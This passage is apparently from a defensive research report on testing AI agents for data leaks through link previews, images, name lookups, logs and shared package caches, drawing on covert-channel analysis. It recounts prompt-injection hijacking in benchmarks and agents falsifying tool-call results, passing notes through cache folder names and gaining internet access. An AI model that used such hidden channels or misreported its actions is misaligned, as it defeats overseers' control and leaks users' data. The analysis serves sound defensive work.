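Researchers have since extended or replaced AgentDojo, mainly to make the tasks harder and the attacks more realistic. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan as it learns more. All 60 AgentDyn tasks do, and each includes a harmless third-party instruction that the agent has to follow, which exposes defences that look safe because they ignore every instruction they encounter. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in one AgentDojo task the planted text overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent would have failed however well it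 resisted the attack.

Government testers have also relied on simulated services. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a version of AgentDojo that the agency had repaired and extended with a working Linux command line and new attacks, such as sending all the user's cloud files to a stranger. These thefts are serious, but the agent commits them through explicit actions. CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* quotes the agency's report as saying that hijacked agents stole login details "all in a simulated environment".

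The largest contests work similarly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and more than 60,000 violations of the agents' policies. In the 2026 contest, 18 of the 41 scenarios gave agents tools such as e-mail or shopping, and a language model or a prepared script supplied the tools' replies. Another 15 involved coding, some with copies of real software projects, and eight used web pages built for the contest.

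For most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model to check whether the agent's final answer hid it. Neither examined network traffic.

Some newer tests record more. *AgentCanary* (2026) adds file changes, network activity and running programs to the record of each tool call. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) bases its verdicts on tool calls, replies and the state of the environment. *HazardAuditor* (2026) judges an agent by its tool calls and what it produces, and counts an attempted theft even if the attempt fails. That is a sensible way to assess a model, but the judge would count an ordinary-looking link in a chat message only if it recognised the link as a way to send data out.

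*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeClawArena, the test closest to real use. SafeClawArena runs the actual software of OpenClaw and two related products, plants marked dummy passwords, and searches for them in nine places, including the agent's replies, its memory and its log. Across its 406 tasks, attacks succeeded 20 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the product and the model.

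SafeClawArena can detect a password that ends up in a log. In one group of tasks, an innocent request leads the agent to read its own log and disclose what it finds there. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully secure, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 on these tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, both on the most heavily protected product. But the benchmark replaces Google's e-mail, chat and other services with a program that records each command, so no real traffic leaves and Google's servers don't fetch any previews.

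| Test | What is real | Automatic features it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | The model | None |
| Li and colleagues | The model | None |
| CAISI, 2025 | The model and a Linux command line | None scored |
| Dziemian and colleagues | The model and some software projects | None scored |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues | The model and teams of agents | Logs, though not in the main results |
| Niu and colleagues | The whole agent product | The agent's own log |

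None of these tests includes the chat window of a commercial assistant, a messaging company's preview service or a name resolver that the tester monitors. Testers have good reasons to use simulated services, which are cheap and safe and give every model the same test, whereas the real Slack can change from one week to the next. But a good benchmark score therefore gives almost no evidence of whether data can leak through images, previews or name lookups. Researchers found the leaks in Copilot, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Slack connector by testing the products themselves.

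### A test with a dummy secret

A better test would use the finished product, give it a fake secret and record where the secret went. For an agent that posts in Slack, it could work like this:

1. The tester creates a Slack workspace with no real data and gives the agent a dummy secret, such as an invented customer number that appears nowhere else.
2. The tester sets up a web server and a name server that log every request, on machines the agent doesn't control.
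3. With every automatic feature off, the agent posts a link to the test server with the dummy secret in the address. No request should arrive.
4. The tester turns on one feature, repeats the run with a new secret, and turns the feature off again.
5. As a control, the agent does the same work with a link that contains no secret. The tester also posts a link by hand with previews on, to confirm that the server records a request when there is one.

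Each run should use a new secret and a new address. A messaging service may cache a link's preview, so a second test with the same link might produce no request even though the feature is on. A new secret also lets the tester match a late request to the run that caused it.

The tester has to keep the traffic records away from the agent because OpenAI's agents were able to falsify the results of their own tool calls. The tester also needs to test the interface that people will use. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside different agent software. The same applies to different versions of one product, since OpenAI's first check on image addresses was missing from two of its apps.

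In this procedure the tester asks the agent to post the link. This shows whether the channel is open regardless of why an agent would use it, so the result applies to both misaligned and hijacked agents. To find out whether an outsider could make the agent use the channel, the tester would run a second series with instructions planted in a page or an e-mail. If the tester mixes the two series, a model that resists the planted instructions can make an open channel look closed, and the leak may appear when the developer switches to another model.

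A test server can't detect a leak through a log or a shared cache, because these channels send it no request. To check them, the tester can sign in with an account that should not have access, or start a second agent in a separate sandbox, and search for the dummy secret there. For inward channels, the tester can put a harmless marker in a page's description and check whether it appears in the model's context.

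Searching for the exact secret can miss leaks, because a model may reword or encode it. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, exact markers accounted for only 8 per cent of the leaks detected. A language model acting as judge found another 82 per cent, which simpler methods had missed. Any unexpected request to the test server is therefore worth checking, even if the secret doesn't appear in it.

A tester must also check that the agent did its job, because an agent that does nothing won't leak anything. *AutoDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark for defences, notes that CaMeL allowed no successful attacks on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks.

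Turning on one feature at a time will miss leaks that need two. Testing every combination of five features takes 32 set-ups, while testing with everything off, everything on, each feature on alone, and each feature off alone takes 12. The run with everything on would reveal any leak that depends on a single pair, unless a third feature blocked it.

Developers need to repeat the whole test after adding a defence. Niu and colleagues found that one product's new notification tool had a required message-text field, and some models filled it with real credentials that they had previously left out.

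Realistic tests carry their own risks, as AISI found when it gave agents open internet access. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Testers can also limit the risks by allowing connections only to the messaging service and the test servers.

### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose an agent leaks in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no leak in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a tester can set this chance to 5 per cent:

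(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A bound of 3/*n* "at 95 per cent confidence" means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one series of tests in 20 would come out clean.

| Runs without a leak | Highest leak rate still allowed at 95 per cent confidence |
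|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 120 harmless pages tested, Lan and colleagues' false alarm rate could therefore be as high as 2.5 per cent. Judging only by their 30 clean runs with the allowlist, the leak rate could be almost 10 per cent. The allowlist rule itself is better evidence, since a developer can read the code and see that it blocks every domain not on the list.

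An attacker can make up for a 1 per cent success rate by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is about 22 per cent. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent.

CAISI's result also shows why independence matters. If each attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The average reached only 80 per cent because some of the five attacks worked far less often than others, even when CAISI repeated them. Runs that share a memory or a cache aren't independent either, since one run can change the next.

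The bound covers only the conditions tested. In CAISI's experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one, which testers had developed for that model, worked 81 per cent of the time. Running the old attack thousands more times would have made the 11 per cent estimate more precise, but it would not have shown that a new attack could succeed far more often.

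Repeating a test adds even less when the feature behaves the same way every time, such as a preview bot that fetches every link. The tester would learn more from using those runs to test another app, another type of link or a newer attack. Testers still need to repeat the test after updates, because the messaging service or the agent's developer can change a default without telling the people who rely on it.

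## How should a deployment's surroundings be inventoried?

To test automatic features one at a time, a tester needs a list of them, and it is easy to leave something off. OpenAI designed its network controls against risks such as uncontrolled outgoing traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of models' network activity, according to its technical report. The risks named in the report do not include messages between agents, although agents could leave messages in the package cache.

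In the 1980s, designers of secure computers had to find every route by which one program could secretly signal to another. With some changes, their method also works for finding the routes an agent could use.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's 1983 paper *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* proposed a systematic way to search for hidden channels. Until then analysts had mostly improvised, so they could not be confident they had found every channel.

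A shared resource is anything that more than one program can change or observe, such as a file. It has attributes, such as its contents, its size and whether a program has locked it. An analyst fills in a table as follows:

1. Write each attribute of each shared resource as a row.
2. Write each operation that programs can perform, such as opening a file, as a column.
3. Put an M where the operation can modify the attribute, and an R where it can reference it, meaning that a program learns something about the attribute.
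4. Add indirect references.
5. Examine every row that contains both letters, and ask whether one program could use the attribute to inform another that should not receive the information.

Kemmerer's example is a small system with eight file operations. A program with read access can open a file, and a program with write access can lock it if nobody has it open. Suppose one program may only read a file and another may only write to it. The reader can still signal to the writer without putting any data in the file. It opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. The writer then tries to lock the file and reads a 1 if the attempt fails or a 0 if it succeeds.

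The indirect references in step 4 are easy to miss. If a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users, any program that can read the list may learn something about the passwords. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file to every operation that reads the list, and repeats this process until there are no more R's to add.

Most pairs of letters are harmless. The two programs may already be allowed to communicate, they may be the same program, or the observer may learn nothing useful. For the rest, the analyst must work out whether a sender and a receiver could use the attribute in practice, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight". The analyst then estimates how much information the channel could carry and decides whether to block it, add noise or ignore it.

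The result of an inventory depends heavily on what the analyst reads. A 1993 US government guide to covert channel analysis, part of *The Rainbow Books*, compared two matrices for three variables in the Secure Xenix operating system, one built from the reference manuals and the other from an automated analysis of the source code. The matrix from the manuals omitted about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. The guide also warns that code for auditing, debugging and performance monitoring often has no formal specification, because its designers considered it irrelevant to security. People overlook agents' logs for much the same reason.

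### From the Orange Book to SC-31

The US Department of Defense's 1980s standard for trusted computers, known as the Orange Book, made this search compulsory for its higher security classes. From class B2 upward, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels and measure or estimate each channel's maximum bandwidth. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, in which one program signals to another by changing how long it has to wait. In the top class, A1, developers also had to justify every channel they left open.

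The current counterpart is SC-31, a control in NIST's catalogue for federal systems. Its text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, requires an organisation to look for possible covert channels in communications within the system and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Optional additions cover testing whether the channels are exploitable, reducing their bandwidth and measuring it in real operation.

NIST does not include SC-31, its control for covert channel analysis, in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organisation does the analysis only if it chooses to or another rule requires it. NIST recommends the analysis where information might cross between security domains, for example when a system holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. An agent that reads private files and posts in a chat service is in a similar position. However,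 SC-31 refers to communications "within the system", which could lead an organisation to leave out the chat company's servers, where link previews are generated.

### Adapting the method to agents

An analyst using Kemmerer's method had a description of the whole system, but a company that deploys an agent usually depends on services whose code it can't read. The receiver of a hidden message may also be a stranger's web server. It therefore makes sense to start the inventory with the things that react to the agent, and to record who controls each one.

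1. List every component that reacts to the agent's text, files or requests.
2. For each one, record the trigger, the actor, the destination, the readers, the lifetime and the owner.
3. Follow reactions to reactions.
4. Compare the list with captured traffic.
5. Decide whether to remove, restrict, monitor or accept each feature.
6. Repeat the work after each product change.

The trigger is what the agent does to activate the feature. The actor is the software that responds, and the company needs to know where it runs because a firewall can stop only traffic that passes through it. The readers include anyone who can see the data in transit or at its destination. The lifetime is how long the data stays readable, and the owner is the person or team able to change the feature.

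Suppose an invented company writes software for several clients and gives each client's project its own copy of a coding assistant. The assistant reads bug reports from the public, so outsiders can put text in its context. It tests code in a sandbox with no direct internet connection and posts its results in the company's team chat. Employees can also read its longer answers in a browser. The company's first list might look like this:

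| Feature | Trigger | Actor | Destination | Readers | Lifetime | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview fetcher | A link in a chat message | Chat company's servers | The linked site | The site's operator | Unknown | Assistant team |
| Image display | An image in an answer | Employee's browser | The image's host | The host's operator | Unknown | Web team |
| Name resolver | A server name in a command | Company's resolver | The domain's name server | The domain's owner | Unknown | Network team |
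| Log store | A tool call or an error | Log collector | Central store and an outside analytics company | Engineers and the analytics company's staff | 90 days in the store, unknown outside | Operations team |
| E-mail notifier | A mention of a person | Chat company's servers | That person's mailbox | The recipient | Until the recipient deletes it | Chat administrator |
| Package cache | A request for a package | Cache server | The public registry and the cache's own records | The registry's operator and every copy of the assistant | Until somebody empties the cache | Build team |

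Several lifetimes are unknown because an outsider's server may keep its logs forever. For planning, the company should assume that unknown lifetimes are permanent and unknown readers are outsiders. Each row should also note anything that comes back. For example, the preview fetcher brings in a page's title and description, and the cache brings in code.

### The preview fetcher

The assistant can do its job without previews, so the company decides to remove the feature. The assistant team turns off both kinds of preview in the assistant's messages, then posts a test link and sees no request on the test server.

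Following the reactions further changes this decision. When a command fails, the log collector stores the error. Suppose an alert program also watches the log store and posts serious errors in the team chat. The alert quotes the error, which may contain a link that the assistant wrote. The alert program is a separate chat app with its own settings, and its link previews are still on. The chat company's servers would fetch the link, and private data could leak even though the assistant's own previews were off.

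The route linked two rows that looked unconnected, the log store and the preview fetcher, through an alert program missing from the first list. The company adds that program to the list and turns off its previews too. The company should also check the e-mail notifier, because an e-mail that quotes one of the assistant's messages may load an image when somebody opens it.

OpenAI's incident included a chain of this sort. During the break-in at Hugging Face, agents had a public screenshot service open a web page they had written. The page's code requested information from other services and displayed it, and the agents read it from the screenshot. OpenAI calls this a "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools in unexpected ways". Someone who assessed the screenshot service alone might have recorded only that it returned pictures.

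A company can't follow every chain to its end, so it can stop where the information reaches people who are already entitled to it, or where it enters an outside service whose workings the company can't see. In the second case, the company should record in that row that it doesn't know what happens next. Similarly, under the 1993 guide, an analyst can skip looking for indirect references in a system known only from its manuals, because doing so reveals nothing more about flows inside the system.

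Drawing the routes side by side helps in choosing a control. Matsuoka does this for attacks on AI agents and looks for "cut sets", combinations of controls that together block every route and include no unnecessary control. In the invented company, turning off the assistant's previews blocks one route to an outside site but leaves the route through the alert program open. If the chat service had a setting to turn off previews throughout the channel, using it would block both.

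### The package cache

The assistant needs software packages, so the company can't simply remove the cache. Kemmerer's original table is useful here because copies of the assistant that work for different clients share the cache but should not exchange information.

| What the cache holds | Install a package | Request a missing package | Create a folder | List the contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
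| Stored packages | R, M | | | R |
| Names of failed requests | | M | | R |
| Folder names | | | M | R |

Each row has both letters, so each could carry a message. OpenAI's agents used folder names and records of requests to do this. The company could block the channels in the two lower rows by stopping the assistants from creating folders and listing their contents.

The top row would stay open because installing a package both changes the cache and reveals something about its contents. The cache has to download a package from the registry the first time anyone requests it, so later requests are faster. One copy of the assistant can therefore infer something about what another copy has requested from how long an install takes.

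According to a UT Austin lecture, the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did use it to analyse a timing channel between two programs sharing a processor, but only after adding a clock to the matrix. In both examples, the matrix shows which attribute is shared, but the analyst has to think of measuring the delay.

The guide also describes a stricter test called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Let A and B be two copies of the assistant, and let *w* be any sequence of their actions that ends with a request from B. Write B(*w*) for the answer B receives, and *w*/A for the same sequence with all of A's actions deleted. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible *w*,

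B(*w*) = B(*w*/A)

A feature passes the test if B would see exactly the same thing had A never acted. The shared cache fails because, if A installs a new package and B then lists the cache's contents, B sees an entry that would be missing without A. Hiding the list removes that difference, but the cache still fails if what B sees includes how long it waits for a response.

The company can run B's task twice from the same starting state, with A busy the first time and idle the second, and compare what B sees. A difference that disappears whenever A is idle would reveal a channel. Finding no difference would rule out a channel only for the sequences the company tried, and it can't try every possible one.

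The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each client, which uses more storage and repeats some downloads. Copies working for the same client would still share a cache, but they are already allowed to communicate. The company also makes the caches read-only for the assistants and has each cache fetch only approved packages, since an assistant could otherwise send data to the registry in an invented package name. Requests to the registry would still reveal which approved packages a project uses. The company might accept that, with a written reason and a review date, much as the Orange Book required for its top class.

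For the other features, the company could block outside images, let the resolver answer only for approved names and limit notifications to employees. It needs the logs for investigations, so it would restrict who can read them, send less to the analytics company and monitor the rest. Monitoring counts as a decision only if the row names someone who will act on an alarm.

### Comparing the list with real traffic

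The company then runs the assistant on ordinary tasks and matches every destination in the captured traffic to a row in the inventory. Any destination without a match may belong to a feature nobody knew about. The company also needs to check listed features that produced no traffic, because they may be off, rarely triggered or running on somebody else's servers.

Comparing the log of tool calls with records of what the tools actually did can uncover behaviour that no documentation would mention. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes tools that perform their stated function while also doing something hidden. For example, an e-mail tool might send the requested message and silently copy it to an attacker. The log of tool calls would show an ordinary e-mail to the intended recipient, but captured mail traffic or the mail server's records could reveal the extra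 one.

A single inventory may not cover every use of the same agent. OpenAI applied different network rules to different research workloads, some of which could reach the internet through a controlled web cache. An inventory of one configuration would have been wrong for the others. In the invented company, a project whose chat includes the client's staff needs its own entry for who can read the messages.

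### What current guidance asks for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) gives EchoLeak as an example of "agent goal hijack", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as malicious content that changes an agent's aims or decisions. This heading describes only how the attack began. A team that used it as a checklist might work on the model's resistance to planted instructions and never look at the image that carried the data out.

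The next heading, tool misuse, has a related gap. It covers agents that use legitimate tools in harmful ways, but a chat company's preview bot isn't one of the agent's tools. OWASP's list ranks risks, so readers shouldn't expect a full search procedure from it. A separate OWASP guide includes a reference architecture for agents and example threat models, and a company could add its ambient features to a similar diagram.

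MITRE's ATLAS directly covers at least one ambient feature in its entry *LLM Response Rendering*, which deals with data leaks through images that load without a click. A separate entry, which the security company Zenity helped to add, covers leaks through an agent's own tools, where the agent writes stolen data into e-mails, documents or customer records. Together, the two entries nearly match the distinction between ambient features and explicit actions.

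ATLAS fits misaligned agents less well because MITRE defines all 16 of its tactics, the broad goals under which it groups techniques, by what "the adversary" is trying to do. OpenAI's agents started their message board without any outside adversary. A security team could treat the agent itself as the adversary, but it would have to think of that without a prompt from the catalogue. A team that starts by asking who would attack it may never consider that two of its own agents could exchange notes.

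NIST's SC-31 requires the right kind of search, but it was written for conventional systems and is optional for most of them. CAISI's request for information on agent security was a call for outside evidence and advice, so it doesn't require anyone to list ambient features. A company that wants to follow current guidance could use SC-31 as the requirement to search and ATLAS for part of what to search for. OWASP (2026) also links the latest edition of its list for language model applications to the NIST and MITRE frameworks, which should make it easier to report findings in terms an auditor will recognise.

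Some AI developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inventory would be valuable evidence in a safety case because a claim such as "this agent cannot send client data outside the company" depends on knowing the possible exits, and a reader can check a list of exits more easily than a general assurance. For each exit, the safety case should state whether the evidence comes from documentation, a test or captured traffic. Matsuoka warns against treating evidence for single steps as proof that a whole attack has happened. The same caution applies to defences, since separate tests of the log store and the preview setting would not show that the route through the alert program was closed.

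### Affordances

In its 2023 framework for auditing AI systems, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities that a system's environment gives it to influence the world. Examples include internet access, tools, and people who act on the system's advice.

The framework distinguishes what a system can do with its current affordances, what it could eventually do by using them to gain others, and what it could do with any imaginable affordances. OpenAI's agents illustrate all three. They had the skill to attack outside websites but no internet connection until they gained one through the package cache. An audit that recorded "no internet access" would have correctly described their initial situation but missed the access they could gain.

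An audit of an agent should include ambient features such as the preview fetcher, which lets the agent influence an outside server even though nobody listed it as a tool. For the same reason, connecting an agent to a new chat service should count as a change to the agent's abilities, even though the model stays the same.

An auditor finds affordances by taking an inventory, which should cover whatever the agent could reach from where it starts. The concept of affordances helps set that limit, but it doesn't provide a way to search, so an auditor could accept the definition and still overlook the alert program in the invented company.

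### Can a list ever be complete?

Kemmerer said that the matrix could increase an analyst's confidence but could not guarantee that every channel had been found, and Lampson had doubted that anyone could find them all. Tom Van Vleck, who worked on the early operating system Multics, went further in a recollection published by Multicians, concluding that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". If one program's activity can make another wait, the delay can pass information to the second. Two agents on the same machine share its processor, memory and disk, so a list of every channel between them would have no obvious end.

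This objection is weaker than it sounds for most companies, because the leaks in Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT went through images, previews and name lookups, all of which a six-row list would have included. The objection is stronger for a laboratory that tests highly capable agents, because such agents may look for unusual routes when the easy ones are closed. Such a laboratory should run agents that must stay separate on separate machines where it can, since that removes many shared resources without anyone having to list them.

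Default denial also helps with features that nobody has thought of. The company blocks every automatic feature and destination until somebody approves it, so an unknown feature stays off unless it belongs to something already approved. This works for the company's own sandbox and resolver, but the company can't block a feature that runs on the chat provider's servers and has no setting to turn it off.

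The approved list can also contain mistakes. Willison describes a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding agent, whose browser could visit only approved sites. The default list included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests, so an attacker could collect data there. AI services can pose the same risk. MITRE lists a technique in which malicious software has a public AI assistant fetch an attacker's address, so the traffic appears to go only to a trusted company. Every approved destination therefore needs its own row in the inventory, stating what it will fetch for its users and who can read what they send.

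### What if a vendor changes a feature?

A chat company can turn on a new kind of preview overnight, making last month's inventory wrong. Changes can also be malicious. According to MITRE's catalogue, a harmful tool may start out legitimate and gain its hidden function in an update, after people have come to trust it. Installed copies can remain harmful after the tool has been withdrawn.

Captured traffic shows what software is doing now, even if its documentation is wrong. But the company can't capture the chat provider's own preview requests. To detect those, a program can post a harmless link every day from the assistant's account, with the assistant's settings, that leads to the company's own test server. If a request arrives, previews are on again. The test takes little effort once the server exists, but it detects only changes that the link can trigger, so a link to a web page would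 miss a new feature that reacts only to documents.

Vendors know what their products do automatically and could save their customers much of this work by publishing it. A useful notice would be similar to the table above, giving each feature's trigger, the servers that act, what they contact, the default setting and the date of the last change.

Existing security notices don't serve this purpose, because vendors publish them for flaws, and an ambient feature may be working as designed. A researcher whom Willison quotes reported that Antigravity could leak data through images, and Google classified the report as "intended behavior". Whether or not Google was right, customers needed to know that the product loaded such images. A duty to disclose automatic features would apply even if the vendor didn't consider them dangerous.

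The notice would probably help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to know about every feature and an attacker needs only one. It would give attackers some information, and vendors may object for that reason, but attackers can already find these features the way researchers repeatedly have, by posting a link and watching a server log. Until vendors publish such notices, customers should rely on default denial for the components they control and regular tests for the rest.

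### Is the cost too high?

Thorough searches have taken a lot of work. According to *The Rainbow Books*, applying one detailed method to the source code of Secure Xenix by hand took two programmer-years. Automated tools also produced many false alarms. On a secure system called SCOMP, one tool left 68 suspicious flows for people to examine, of which 14 caused covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a program of about 20 lines, and all but one were false.

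An inventory of a deployment is much coarser than that because it lists features rather than variables inside a program. A first six-row table should take days rather than years. Much of it can be reused, since a chat service's previews work the same way for every agent that posts there. Language models can probably draft parts of the inventory from documentation and source code, but people would need to check those drafts against captured traffic, especially if the drafting model is from the same family as the agents under review.

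The company can also save effort by turning off unneeded features before starting the analysis. It should then analyse in detail those features, such as the package cache, that the agent needs and that sit next to sensitive data. For an assistant that reads only public documents, can't change anything and shares nothing with other agents, the company may need little more than the first list.

### Who can do which part?

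According to NIST's guidance on SC-31, as reproduced by CSF Tools, developers are in the best position to identify where covert channels might arise. This is true of the parts they build, since an agent's developer knows how its window displays images, what it writes to its logs and which commands it runs without asking. The developer should supply the inventory rows for those parts with the product, turn off features the agent doesn't need and say when an update changes a row.

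The same developer can't know which chat service a customer will use, whether outsiders are in the channel or which company analyses the customer's logs. Only the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, can fill in those entries and trace how products from different vendors react to each other. In the invented company, neither the assistant's developer nor the chat provider would have known about the alert program.

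The deployer also has to make one person responsible for the whole list. If OpenAI had kept an inventory that listed the cache, the staff who first saw the message board would have had an obvious place to record it for the people who later led the response.

An outside evaluator can look for rows that both have missed. Insiders tend to test the features they already know about, whereas an evaluator who has examined many deployments may recognise a chain seen in another one. The evaluator can also run the dummy-secret tests and report which entries are supported by evidence and which only by a vendor's statement. The evaluator needs the real settings, a test account in each connected service and permission to capture traffic, because none of the inventory can be checked with access to the model alone.
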